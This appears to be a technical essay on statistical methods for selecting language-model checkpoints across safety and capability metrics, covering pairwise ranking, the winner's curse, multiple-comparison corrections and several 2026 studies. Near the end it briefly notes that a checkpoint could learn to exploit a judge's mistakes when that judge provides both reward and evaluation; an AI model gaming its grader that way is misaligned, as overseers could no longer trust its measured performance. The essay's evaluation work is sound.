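One way to rank checkpoints is to count how many others each one beats. *Can Pre-training Indicators Reliably Predict Fine-tuning Outcomes of LLMs?* (2025) ranks versions of a language model this way. A classifier predicts the probability that one version will do better than another after fine-tuning, and a version gets a point for each comparison in which its probability is above 0.5.

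Counting pairwise wins avoids averaging scores across metrics, but it ties the checkpoints in a three-way cycle and treats a win at a probability of 0.51 the same as one at 0.99. Checkpoints on the Pareto front usually don't beat one another, so the count has to include wins over checkpoints that are already eliminated. A checkpoint could then rank first because the developer happened to save many weak copies that it beats.

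Another option is to rank all members of a cycle equally. Corne and Knowles (2007), in *Techniques for Highly Multiobjective Optimisation*, tested this with a rule that prefers whichever candidate is better on more objectives. In random groups of 50 candidates, the rule often left only a few distinct ranks, especially with many objectives.

### Averaging the probability of winning

The developer can instead average each checkpoint's probability of beating the others:

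$$b_A = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{B \ne A} \Pr(A \text{ beats } B),$$

where $N$ is the number of checkpoints. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) calls this the Borda count, after a voting method that gives candidates points for their position on each ballot. *MMTEB* (2025), a benchmark for models that turn text into vectors, treats each task as a voter and ranks models by Borda count.

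This always gives a ranking, possibly with ties, but it reintroduces averaging. If the scores come from separate prompts and ties are split, it is equivalent to ranking checkpoints by their average percentile among all the checkpoints' scores. Averaging over several metrics as well produces an equally weighted composite score, in percentiles instead of the original units. The developer has then made the trade-off between capability and safety that Pareto dominance was meant to avoid, and the percentiles again don't show how bad a disastrous score is.

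The ranking also depends on which other checkpoints are in the pool. Suppose A beats B on three of five benchmarks, and the developer then adds a third checkpoint, C.

| Benchmarks | Order, best first |
|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | A, B, C |
| 4, 5 | B, C, A |

Without C, A has the higher win rate, 60% against B's 40%. Adding C leaves A's average at 60% but raises B's to 70%, putting B first, because B dominates C, beating it on every benchmark. Removing dominated checkpoints before averaging prevents this reversal, but adding an undominated checkpoint could still change the order.

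When win rates are averaged instead of scores, a huge gain on one benchmark can't do more than move a model to first place there. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many tasks a developer would have to train on to move a given model to the top of a leaderboard. For 4,507 models on the 24 tasks of BIG-Bench Hard, the median was 22 tasks under mean win rate and 13 under mean score. Win rates may therefore suit a developer who suspects that test questions have leaked into the training data.

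The method of averaging often matters little when the models differ mainly in overall strength. *DashArena* (2026), which tests how well models build interactive dashboards, ranked eight models in the same order by average win rate and by a Bradley–Terry model, which fits a single strength score to each competitor. But a Bradley–Terry model can't reveal a cycle, because it assumes that one score per competitor explains every comparison.

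On routing and scheduling problems with 5 to 20 objectives, Corne and Knowles found that average rank within the front usually guided an evolutionary search better than six other methods. Summing the normalised scores often did worse than choosing at random, perhaps because it kept the search near the middle of the front. Corne and Knowles judged each method by the whole set of solutions it found, so their results don't show which method picks the best single checkpoint.

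### The probability of being selected

Marceau-Caron and Schoenauer (2014), in *Racing Multi-Objective Selection Probabilities*, compare all candidates together rather than in pairs. They repeatedly measure the group, apply the selection rule each time and count how often each candidate is selected. To save evaluations, they stop measuring a candidate once it is clearly selected or rejected. A developer could do something similar by bootstrapping the test results and recording which checkpoint wins each time.

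This produces one number per checkpoint, so the ranking can't cycle, but it can favor checkpoints with less consistent scores. If we draw one score from each checkpoint in the dice example, A and B each have the highest score in 10 of the 27 combinations and C in only 7, even though all three have the same mean and the same average probability of winning a pairwise comparison. C comes last because its scores are the least spread out, and being the best of three requires an unusually high score. Consistent scores are a poor reason to reject a checkpoint on a safety metric.

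### An order of priority

A developer who puts safety first can compare checkpoints on safety and use capability only to break ties. This avoids averaging across metrics, since no gain in capability can make up for a clear loss of safety. But if a "tie" means that it is unclear which checkpoint is safer, cycles can return even with only two metrics.

Suppose A scores 2 on safety and 0 on capability, B scores 1 on both, and C scores 0 on safety and 2 on capability. The safety differences again have a standard deviation of 2, while capability is known precisely. At a threshold of 0.75, a 1-point safety gap is undecided, so B beats A on capability, and C beats B on capability. The 2-point safety gap between A and C is decisive, so A beats C on safety.

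The developer can prevent this by comparing every checkpoint with a single reference. For example, they could find the checkpoint with the best safety score, remove any that are clearly less safe, and choose the most capable of the rest. Here that removes C and selects B. A fixed safety limit also works, with the advantage that adding a checkpoint doesn't change which of the others are eligible.

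### Human judgement

If the front is small, a person can examine the remaining checkpoints and read their worst responses. Allmendinger and colleagues describe software that helps a decision maker explore the options and their trade-offs before choosing. The alternative is to state preferences in advance, which takes more work as metrics are added. Five metrics need five weights, or ten pairwise comparisons.

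Someone who chooses a checkpoint by judgement, without a formula, still trades one metric against another. In the earlier example, if they pick the checkpoint with 75% accuracy and a 2% failure rate over the one with 72% accuracy and no failures, they accept 2 points of failures for 3 points of accuracy. If the trade-off is linear, they value avoiding a point of failures at no more than 1.5 points of accuracy. Writing this down lets the developer check whether they would accept the same trade-off at the next release.

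## What tests on real checkpoints have found

The highest-scoring of many checkpoints is usually worse than its score suggests. Suppose 20 checkpoints are equally accurate and the developer measures each with a standard error of 2 points. On average, the highest of the 20 scores will be 3.7 points above the true accuracy. Each individual score is unbiased, but the highest one tends to have an error that raised it, an effect statisticians call the winner's curse.

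Noise can also make a checkpoint appear to Pareto-dominate the current model on mean scores when it is no better. If 20 checkpoints are exactly as good as the current model on two metrics with independent errors, each has a one-in-four chance of looking better on both, so the developer should expect five false improvements.

### The size of the bias

When the checkpoints really differ, part of the winner's lead is genuine. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula for the rest. Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of the measured scores, $h^2$ the share of their variance that comes from true differences, and $\kappa_K$ the expected highest value in $K$ draws from a standard normal distribution, which is 1.87 for 20 draws. On a fresh test set, the winner's measured gain over the current model overstates its true gain by an average of

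$$(1-h^2)\,\sigma\,\kappa_K.$$

If the true accuracies have a standard deviation of 1 point and each measurement has a standard error of 2, then $h^2$ is 0.2 and $\sigma$ is 2.24. The winner will score about 4.2 points above the average checkpoint, but its true accuracy will be only 0.8 points above average.

Choosing the checkpoint with the highest score is still sensible, because after equally long tests it also has the highest expected accuracy. Its inflated score is a problem when the developer compares it with something outside the group, such as the current model's score or a safety limit.

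Suppose 20 checkpoints each have a true failure rate of 1%, and each responds to its own 300 harmful requests. Each has a 5% chance of producing no failures, so the chance that at least one produces none is 63%. A developer who picks that checkpoint and applies the rule of three will wrongly conclude, with 95% confidence, that its failure rate is below 1%.

*SOTA or Luck?* (2026), which studies the winner's curse on public leaderboards, points out that keeping the test questions secret doesn't prevent this bias, because it comes from sampling noise. The paper proposes adjusting the scores for selection and publishing how often each model would occupy each rank.

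### Correcting for the number of comparisons

The Bonferroni correction divides the acceptable error rate by the number of comparisons. With 20 checkpoints and an overall error rate of 5%, the rate for each comparison is 0.25%. If the current model's accuracy is known exactly and each new score has a standard error of 2 points, a checkpoint needs a lead of 5.6 points instead of 3.3. For a checkpoint with 300 responses and no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate rises from 1% to 2%.

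Holm's method is less strict but gives the same protection. The developer sorts the comparisons from strongest to weakest evidence, tests the strongest at 5%/20, the next at 5%/19 and so on, and stops at the first result that isn't significant. Both methods work even if the checkpoints' errors are correlated.

The probability rules need a similar adjustment. Suppose the developer compares 20 checkpoints with an equally good current model on two independent metrics, using a flat prior, and knows the current model's scores exactly. At a threshold of 0.75, the joint rule will produce at least one false winner about half the time, and the per-metric rule almost always will. Reducing the chance of any false winner to 5% would require a threshold of about 0.93 for the joint rule and 0.999 for the per-metric rule.

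A developer who has a good estimate of how much checkpoints really differ can correct the scores. In the example where $h^2$ is 0.2, moving every score four fifths of the way towards the group average removes the bias. This keeps the ranking the same but shrinks the winner's lead over the average from 4.2 points to 0.8.

### Testing again on fresh questions

A developer can also remove the bias by choosing a checkpoint on one set of questions and reporting its score on another, because luck on the first set doesn't carry over to the second. But setting questions aside for the second test leaves fewer for choosing the checkpoint.

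Splitting the questions repeatedly reduces this waste. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) developed such a method in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* for choosing among prompts and other configurations of a model. Each split uses some of the questions to give higher-scoring candidates more weight, and the rest to measure the weighted result. The average over many splits estimates how well the selection procedure performs, not the score of the single candidate that the developer releases.

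Reusing old questions can be safe when testing whether a new checkpoint improves on one already chosen. The old checkpoint was chosen for its score on those questions, so that score is probably too high, which makes the new one look worse. Chen and Li (2026), in *When the Winner's Curse Protects*, prove that an exact version of the sign test then keeps the rate of false upgrades at or below 5%, however strongly the checkpoints' answers are correlated.

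A reused question needs only one new answer because the developer already has the other checkpoint's answer, while a fresh question needs a new answer from each checkpoint. So 256 new answers give 256 paired comparisons on reused questions, but only 128 on fresh ones. Chen and Li tested a mixture of reused and fresh questions on helpful and harmful updates to two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. On a word-inflection task, following the test gave accuracy 1.9 points higher than always updating and 4.5 points higher than never updating. On a task of classifying bank customers' queries, the gains were 16.8 and 5.4 points. But the method was not clearly more accurate than a well-calibrated test on fresh questions with the same budget.

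The proof requires the developer to choose the new checkpoint's training recipe before seeing the old results. If the developer instead trains many new checkpoints and picks the one that scores best on the old questions, that checkpoint's score is inflated too, and the protection can disappear.

### Apparent improvements in safety and over-refusal

In *The Safety Operator*, Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2026) tested how often an apparent improvement on two metrics held up on a second test. Their checkpoints were saved versions of a safety instruction given to Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model. The model's weights stayed the same, but the selection problem is the same as with saved weights. They looked for versions with lower attack success and over-refusal rates than the original instruction, which had an attack success rate of 13.8% and an over-refusal rate of 19.6% on the final test.

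The selection test used 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts, with one response to each. The second test used 100 new prompts of each kind, with five responses to each. The table gives results for three forms of instruction, with changes in percentage points and 95% intervals for the candidate that Dherin and colleagues identify as the strongest.

| Form of instruction | Still better on both metrics | Change in attack success | Change in over-refusal |
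|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical vectors | 10 of 11 | −3.9 (−6.7 to −1.0) | −4.0 (−7.0 to −1.1) |
| Text with arbitrary tokens added | 10 of 11 | −2.8 (−4.3 to −1.3) | −3.6 (−6.2 to −0.9) |
| Text with mostly readable words added | 31 of 65 | −3.0 (−4.3 to −1.6) | −0.8 (−9.6 to +7.9) |

A candidate passed the second test if both of its average rates were lower than the original's, even if the differences were not significant. Candidates no better than the original would pass about a quarter of the time, so even 31 of 65 is well above chance. If the candidates were independent, the 95% interval for the share that pass would be about 62–98% for 10 of 11 and 36–60% for 31 of 65. The real uncertainty is larger because many candidates came from the same few optimisation runs and behave alike.

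The intervals in the table are also too narrow as evidence about new prompts, because they reflect variation between the five sets of responses but not the choice of the 100 prompts. The strongest candidates in the table were identified by their results on the second test, so the winner's curse affects their figures again. A third set of prompts would probably show smaller improvements.

Other versions of the experiment had weaker results. With the larger Gemma 3 4B, 380 of 606 candidates passed, counting ties as passes. The original instruction had an attack success rate of 2.4% on that model, or about 12 successes in 500 responses, which left little room for improvement. With a much longer safety instruction on the 1B model, only 1 of 8 candidates passed in the vector form and 3 of 18 with arbitrary tokens added.

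All 18 of those candidates still had lower over-refusal rates on the second test, but 15 had higher attack success rates. The long instruction's attack success rate on the selection prompts was 1.2%, so a candidate with at most one successful attack in 100 responses could look safer. Dherin and colleagues attribute the failures to the optimisation overfitting to the selection prompts. The small number of attacks would have made this hard to notice. When a developer selects for dominance on a common problem and a rare one, the improvement on the rare one is therefore likely to be less reliable.

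The improvements also carried over only partly to AdvBench, a different benchmark. There, 71 of 97 candidates had a lower attack success rate than the original instruction, but the reduction was significant for only three.

### Tests of the ranking rule

A search of arXiv for work since June 2025 found no direct test of probabilistic Pareto dominance on safety and capability metrics. Two papers come close. One uses a bootstrap probability to compare checkpoints, and the other compares a mean rule with a rule based on the worst responses.

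In the first study, *Robust Checkpoint Selection for Multimodal LLMs via Multi-Stage Evaluation and Stability-Aware Ranking*, Meta researchers Xu, Li and Salas (2026) compared fine-tuned versions of a model that answers questions about images, using about 2,400 examples. They use the bootstrap to estimate the probability that one checkpoint's overall score is higher than another's, mainly to decide which pairs to examine more closely. When this probability is near 0.5, they compare the two checkpoints directly and, if that doesn't settle the matter, refer the pair to a person.

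They also propose replacing the mean with a score based on percentiles:

$$S = P_{50} - \beta\,(P_{50}-P_{20}) + \gamma\,(P_{80}-P_{50}).$$

Here $P_{50}$ is the median score, $P_{20}$ and $P_{80}$ are the 20th and 80th percentiles, and β and γ set the penalty for a weak lower tail and the reward for a strong upper one. In their tests, using this score raised a measure of ranking stability from 0.76 to 0.85 and cut the rate of worst-case selection errors from 18.3% to 11.7%. But the score doesn't depend on how bad the worst fifth of responses are. In the earlier one-in-1,000 example, it would select A despite A's rare loss of 1,000.

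Xu and colleagues measured how often the order of two checkpoints reversed between random subsets of the test examples. This flip rate was 32.5% on the original data, which included images with text that even people couldn't read. It fell to 11.2% after they removed those images. Cleaning the data may therefore make a ranking more stable than changing the ranking rule would, at least when the judge can't tell whether many of the answers are right.

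They then compared three ways of ranking the checkpoints by how consistently each one put the same checkpoint first.

| How the judge works | How the results become a ranking | Consistency of the top choice |
|---|---|---|
| Scores each response alone | Average score | 0.38 |
| Ranks four to six responses together | Average rank | 0.82 |
| Compares two responses at a time | Comparisons among the finalists | 0.89 |

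The judge's task changed along with the ranking rule, so these results don't show that ranking by averages is worse than ranking by probabilities. A judge that compares several responses side by side can detect small differences that it would miss when scoring them separately. The last method also chose from fewer checkpoints, which makes a consistent choice easier. A developer could isolate the effect of the ranking rule by applying both rules to the same set of judgements.

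Choosing the same checkpoint every time doesn't show that the choice is right, since a judge that always preferred the longest response would also be consistent. The subsets also overlapped, since each contained 500–800 of the same 2,400 examples, so a new set of examples would probably give less consistent results. The paper compares the bootstrap with ordinary confidence intervals by how well each agrees with results from repeated subsampling, which favours the bootstrap because it is also based on resampling.

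In *StepCOPS*, Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026) kept the judging fixed and changed only the selection rule. Their 24 candidates were all the combinations of six models, two system prompts and two decoding settings. Three judge models scored the responses from 0 to 100 on 11 benchmarks covering safety, toxicity, truthfulness, refusals and factual accuracy. One rule chose the candidate with the highest mean score. Others used the 10th percentile, the score that separates the worst tenth of responses from the rest.

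Their own rule combines a tail measure with a fresh test and a correction for multiple comparisons.

1. Use 4,000 prompts to propose a floor for each candidate, a score that more than 90% of its responses should reach.
2. Use 2,500 fresh prompts to test whether fewer than 10% of the candidate's responses really fall below its floor.
3. Apply Holm's method to the 24 tests and choose the candidate with the highest floor that passes.

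They repeated the whole procedure 500 times and checked the choices on a reference test with 30,000 prompts.

| Rule | Average mean score of the chosen candidate | Average 10th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Highest mean | 82.4 | 49.6 |
| Highest measured 10th percentile | 79.1 | 60.7 |
| Highest floor that passes | 78.6 | 65.1 |

Compared with the mean rule, the full procedure raised the 10th percentile by 15.5 points (95% interval 13.7 to 17.3) and lowered the mean by 3.8 (2.9 to 4.7). Ranking the candidates by their measured 10th percentile alone produced about 11 of the 15.5 points. Under that simpler rule, the chosen candidate's measured 10th percentile was 1.9 points too high on average because of the winner's curse. Holm's method approved an average of 10.8 floors per trial, compared with 7.4 for the Bonferroni correction.

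The mean and tail rules might disagree less often about checkpoints from a single training run. The 24 candidates included models from four families, and an earlier pilot with a single family found no conflict between the two rules. The scores combine safety and other qualities into one number, so the experiment does not test Pareto dominance. The worst tenth of responses is also a much larger group than the rare disasters a developer may fear most.

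### A limit on one metric and a choice on another

A developer can avoid weighting two metrics by setting a minimum on one and, among the checkpoints that meet it, choosing the one that scores best on the other. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware Checkpoint Selection for Domain Generalization*, tested this method on 540 training runs of image classifiers, with 51 checkpoints per run. The classifiers trained on several kinds of images and then had to recognise objects in a kind of image they had not seen.

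The second metric was the quality of the model's probabilities. For example, a well-calibrated model is right 80% of the time when its confidence is 80%. Liu and colleagues kept the checkpoints within 0.5 points of the best validation accuracy, then picked the one whose probabilities scored best on a calibration error and a general measure of fit. On average, about four checkpoints per run met the accuracy requirement.

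They developed the rule on 180 of the runs and evaluated it on the other 360. Choosing the most accurate checkpoint gave an average calibration error on the new kind of image of 2.8 on one dataset and 9.1 on the other. The rule reduced this error by 0.24 (95% interval 0.09 to 0.40). Average accuracy rose by 0.21 points (interval −0.06 to +0.50), so the rule may have had no effect on accuracy.

Without the accuracy requirement, choosing by calibration selected the untrained model from step 0 in about 95% of runs on one dataset, although its accuracy was around 2%. An untrained model can be well calibrated because it has little confidence in any answer and is rarely right. Choosing by safety alone can fail in the same way, since a model that refuses everything gives no harmful responses.

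But a limit on validation accuracy doesn't guarantee accuracy after release. The rule lowered accuracy on the new kind of image in 118 of the 540 runs, and in 76 of those by at least a percentage point. Even on the original kinds of images, the formal guarantee is weak because it has to hold for all 51 checkpoints at once. With three validation sets of 500 images each, it would ensure only that the chosen checkpoint's true accuracy is within about 11 percentage points of the best.

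The benefit also depended on what the developer did after selection. When Liu and colleagues adjusted the selected models' confidence, which takes little computation and leaves the answers unchanged, the two rules ended up with nearly the same calibration error. In a separate set of 180 runs, averaging the weights of several checkpoints gave better accuracy and better probabilities than using their rule to choose one.

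### Spending a testing budget

Testing every checkpoint equally wastes questions on those clearly behind. Suppose a developer can collect 10,000 answers from 20 checkpoints whose true accuracies have a standard deviation of 1 point. If each checkpoint gets 500 questions, the winner will be about 0.8 points better than the average checkpoint. The developer could instead use the same 10,000 answers to test each checkpoint on 250 questions, then test the best five on another 1,000 each and choose the highest overall average. The winner would then be about 1.0 points better than the average checkpoint.

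Racing methods do this gradually. Marceau-Caron and Schoenauer, whose method repeatedly measures a group and counts how often each candidate is selected, use Hoeffding's inequality to decide when to stop. After $t$ rounds, the true selection probability lies within

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2t}}$$

of the observed share with a probability of at least $1-\delta$. With 50 rounds and δ set to 0.05, this margin is 0.19. If one checkpoint has won 80% of the rounds and another 15%, their intervals don't overlap and the second can leave the race. When the remaining candidates are nearly tied, the race can stop early, since choosing between them matters little.

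They compared racing with a fixed number of measurements per candidate on 15 noisy artificial problems. With the best settings for each, racing was significantly better on five, slightly worse on two and about the same on eight. Both problems where racing did worse had Gaussian noise, and three of the five where it did better had noise so heavy-tailed that it has no mean. The results depended strongly on the required confidence. At 95%, many races ran almost to the maximum length, which removed most of the savings.

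Budszuhn and colleagues use the probability of dominance to decide which candidates to measure again. Their method finds the current Pareto front and calculates each candidate's probability of dominating each member. It measures a candidate again only if its highest probability is in a middle range, such as 0.1 to 0.9. Candidates below this range have little chance of joining the front, and those above it can be judged without more evidence. If a candidate has only one measurement, the method uses the noise seen in other candidates.

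In 65% of the simulated cases, this did significantly better than a well-known method that keeps re-measuring the front, and in 25% it did worse. It did about as well as measuring every candidate a fixed number of times, winning 21% of comparisons and losing 22%. The fixed approach did best when noise was skewed so that it couldn't make a candidate look much better than it is, as with low failure rates. But a developer with a fixed set of checkpoints can't use the saved measurements on new candidates, as the search algorithms could, and so has more reason to use them on the leading checkpoints.

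A developer can also stop a test early without any statistical risk. Chen and Li stop as soon as no remaining answers could change the verdict. On a reused question that the old checkpoint has already answered correctly, the new one can at best tie, so the verdict on a bad update is soon settled. Stopping this way skipped up to 71% of the answers for harmful updates and never changed a decision.

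The developer should keep some questions unused until the choice is final, however the budget is divided. Extra testing makes the developer more likely to choose the best checkpoint, but the chosen checkpoint's score on the questions used to select it is still too high.

### How one team chose a checkpoint

*PragReST* (2026) describes how a research team chose a checkpoint of a language model they had trained to understand implied meaning. The team saved a checkpoint after every training step, tested them all on the same newly generated questions, 100 from each section of the material, and selected by accuracy. They removed any question that had appeared in training. The remaining questions shared no items with the benchmarks used for the final results, so the winner's curse doesn't inflate the published scores.

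The judge that marked these answers had also provided the reward during training. A checkpoint that had learned to exploit the judge's mistakes would have gained an advantage in both training and evaluation. Testing on new questions can't correct this, but marking the answers with a different judge might.
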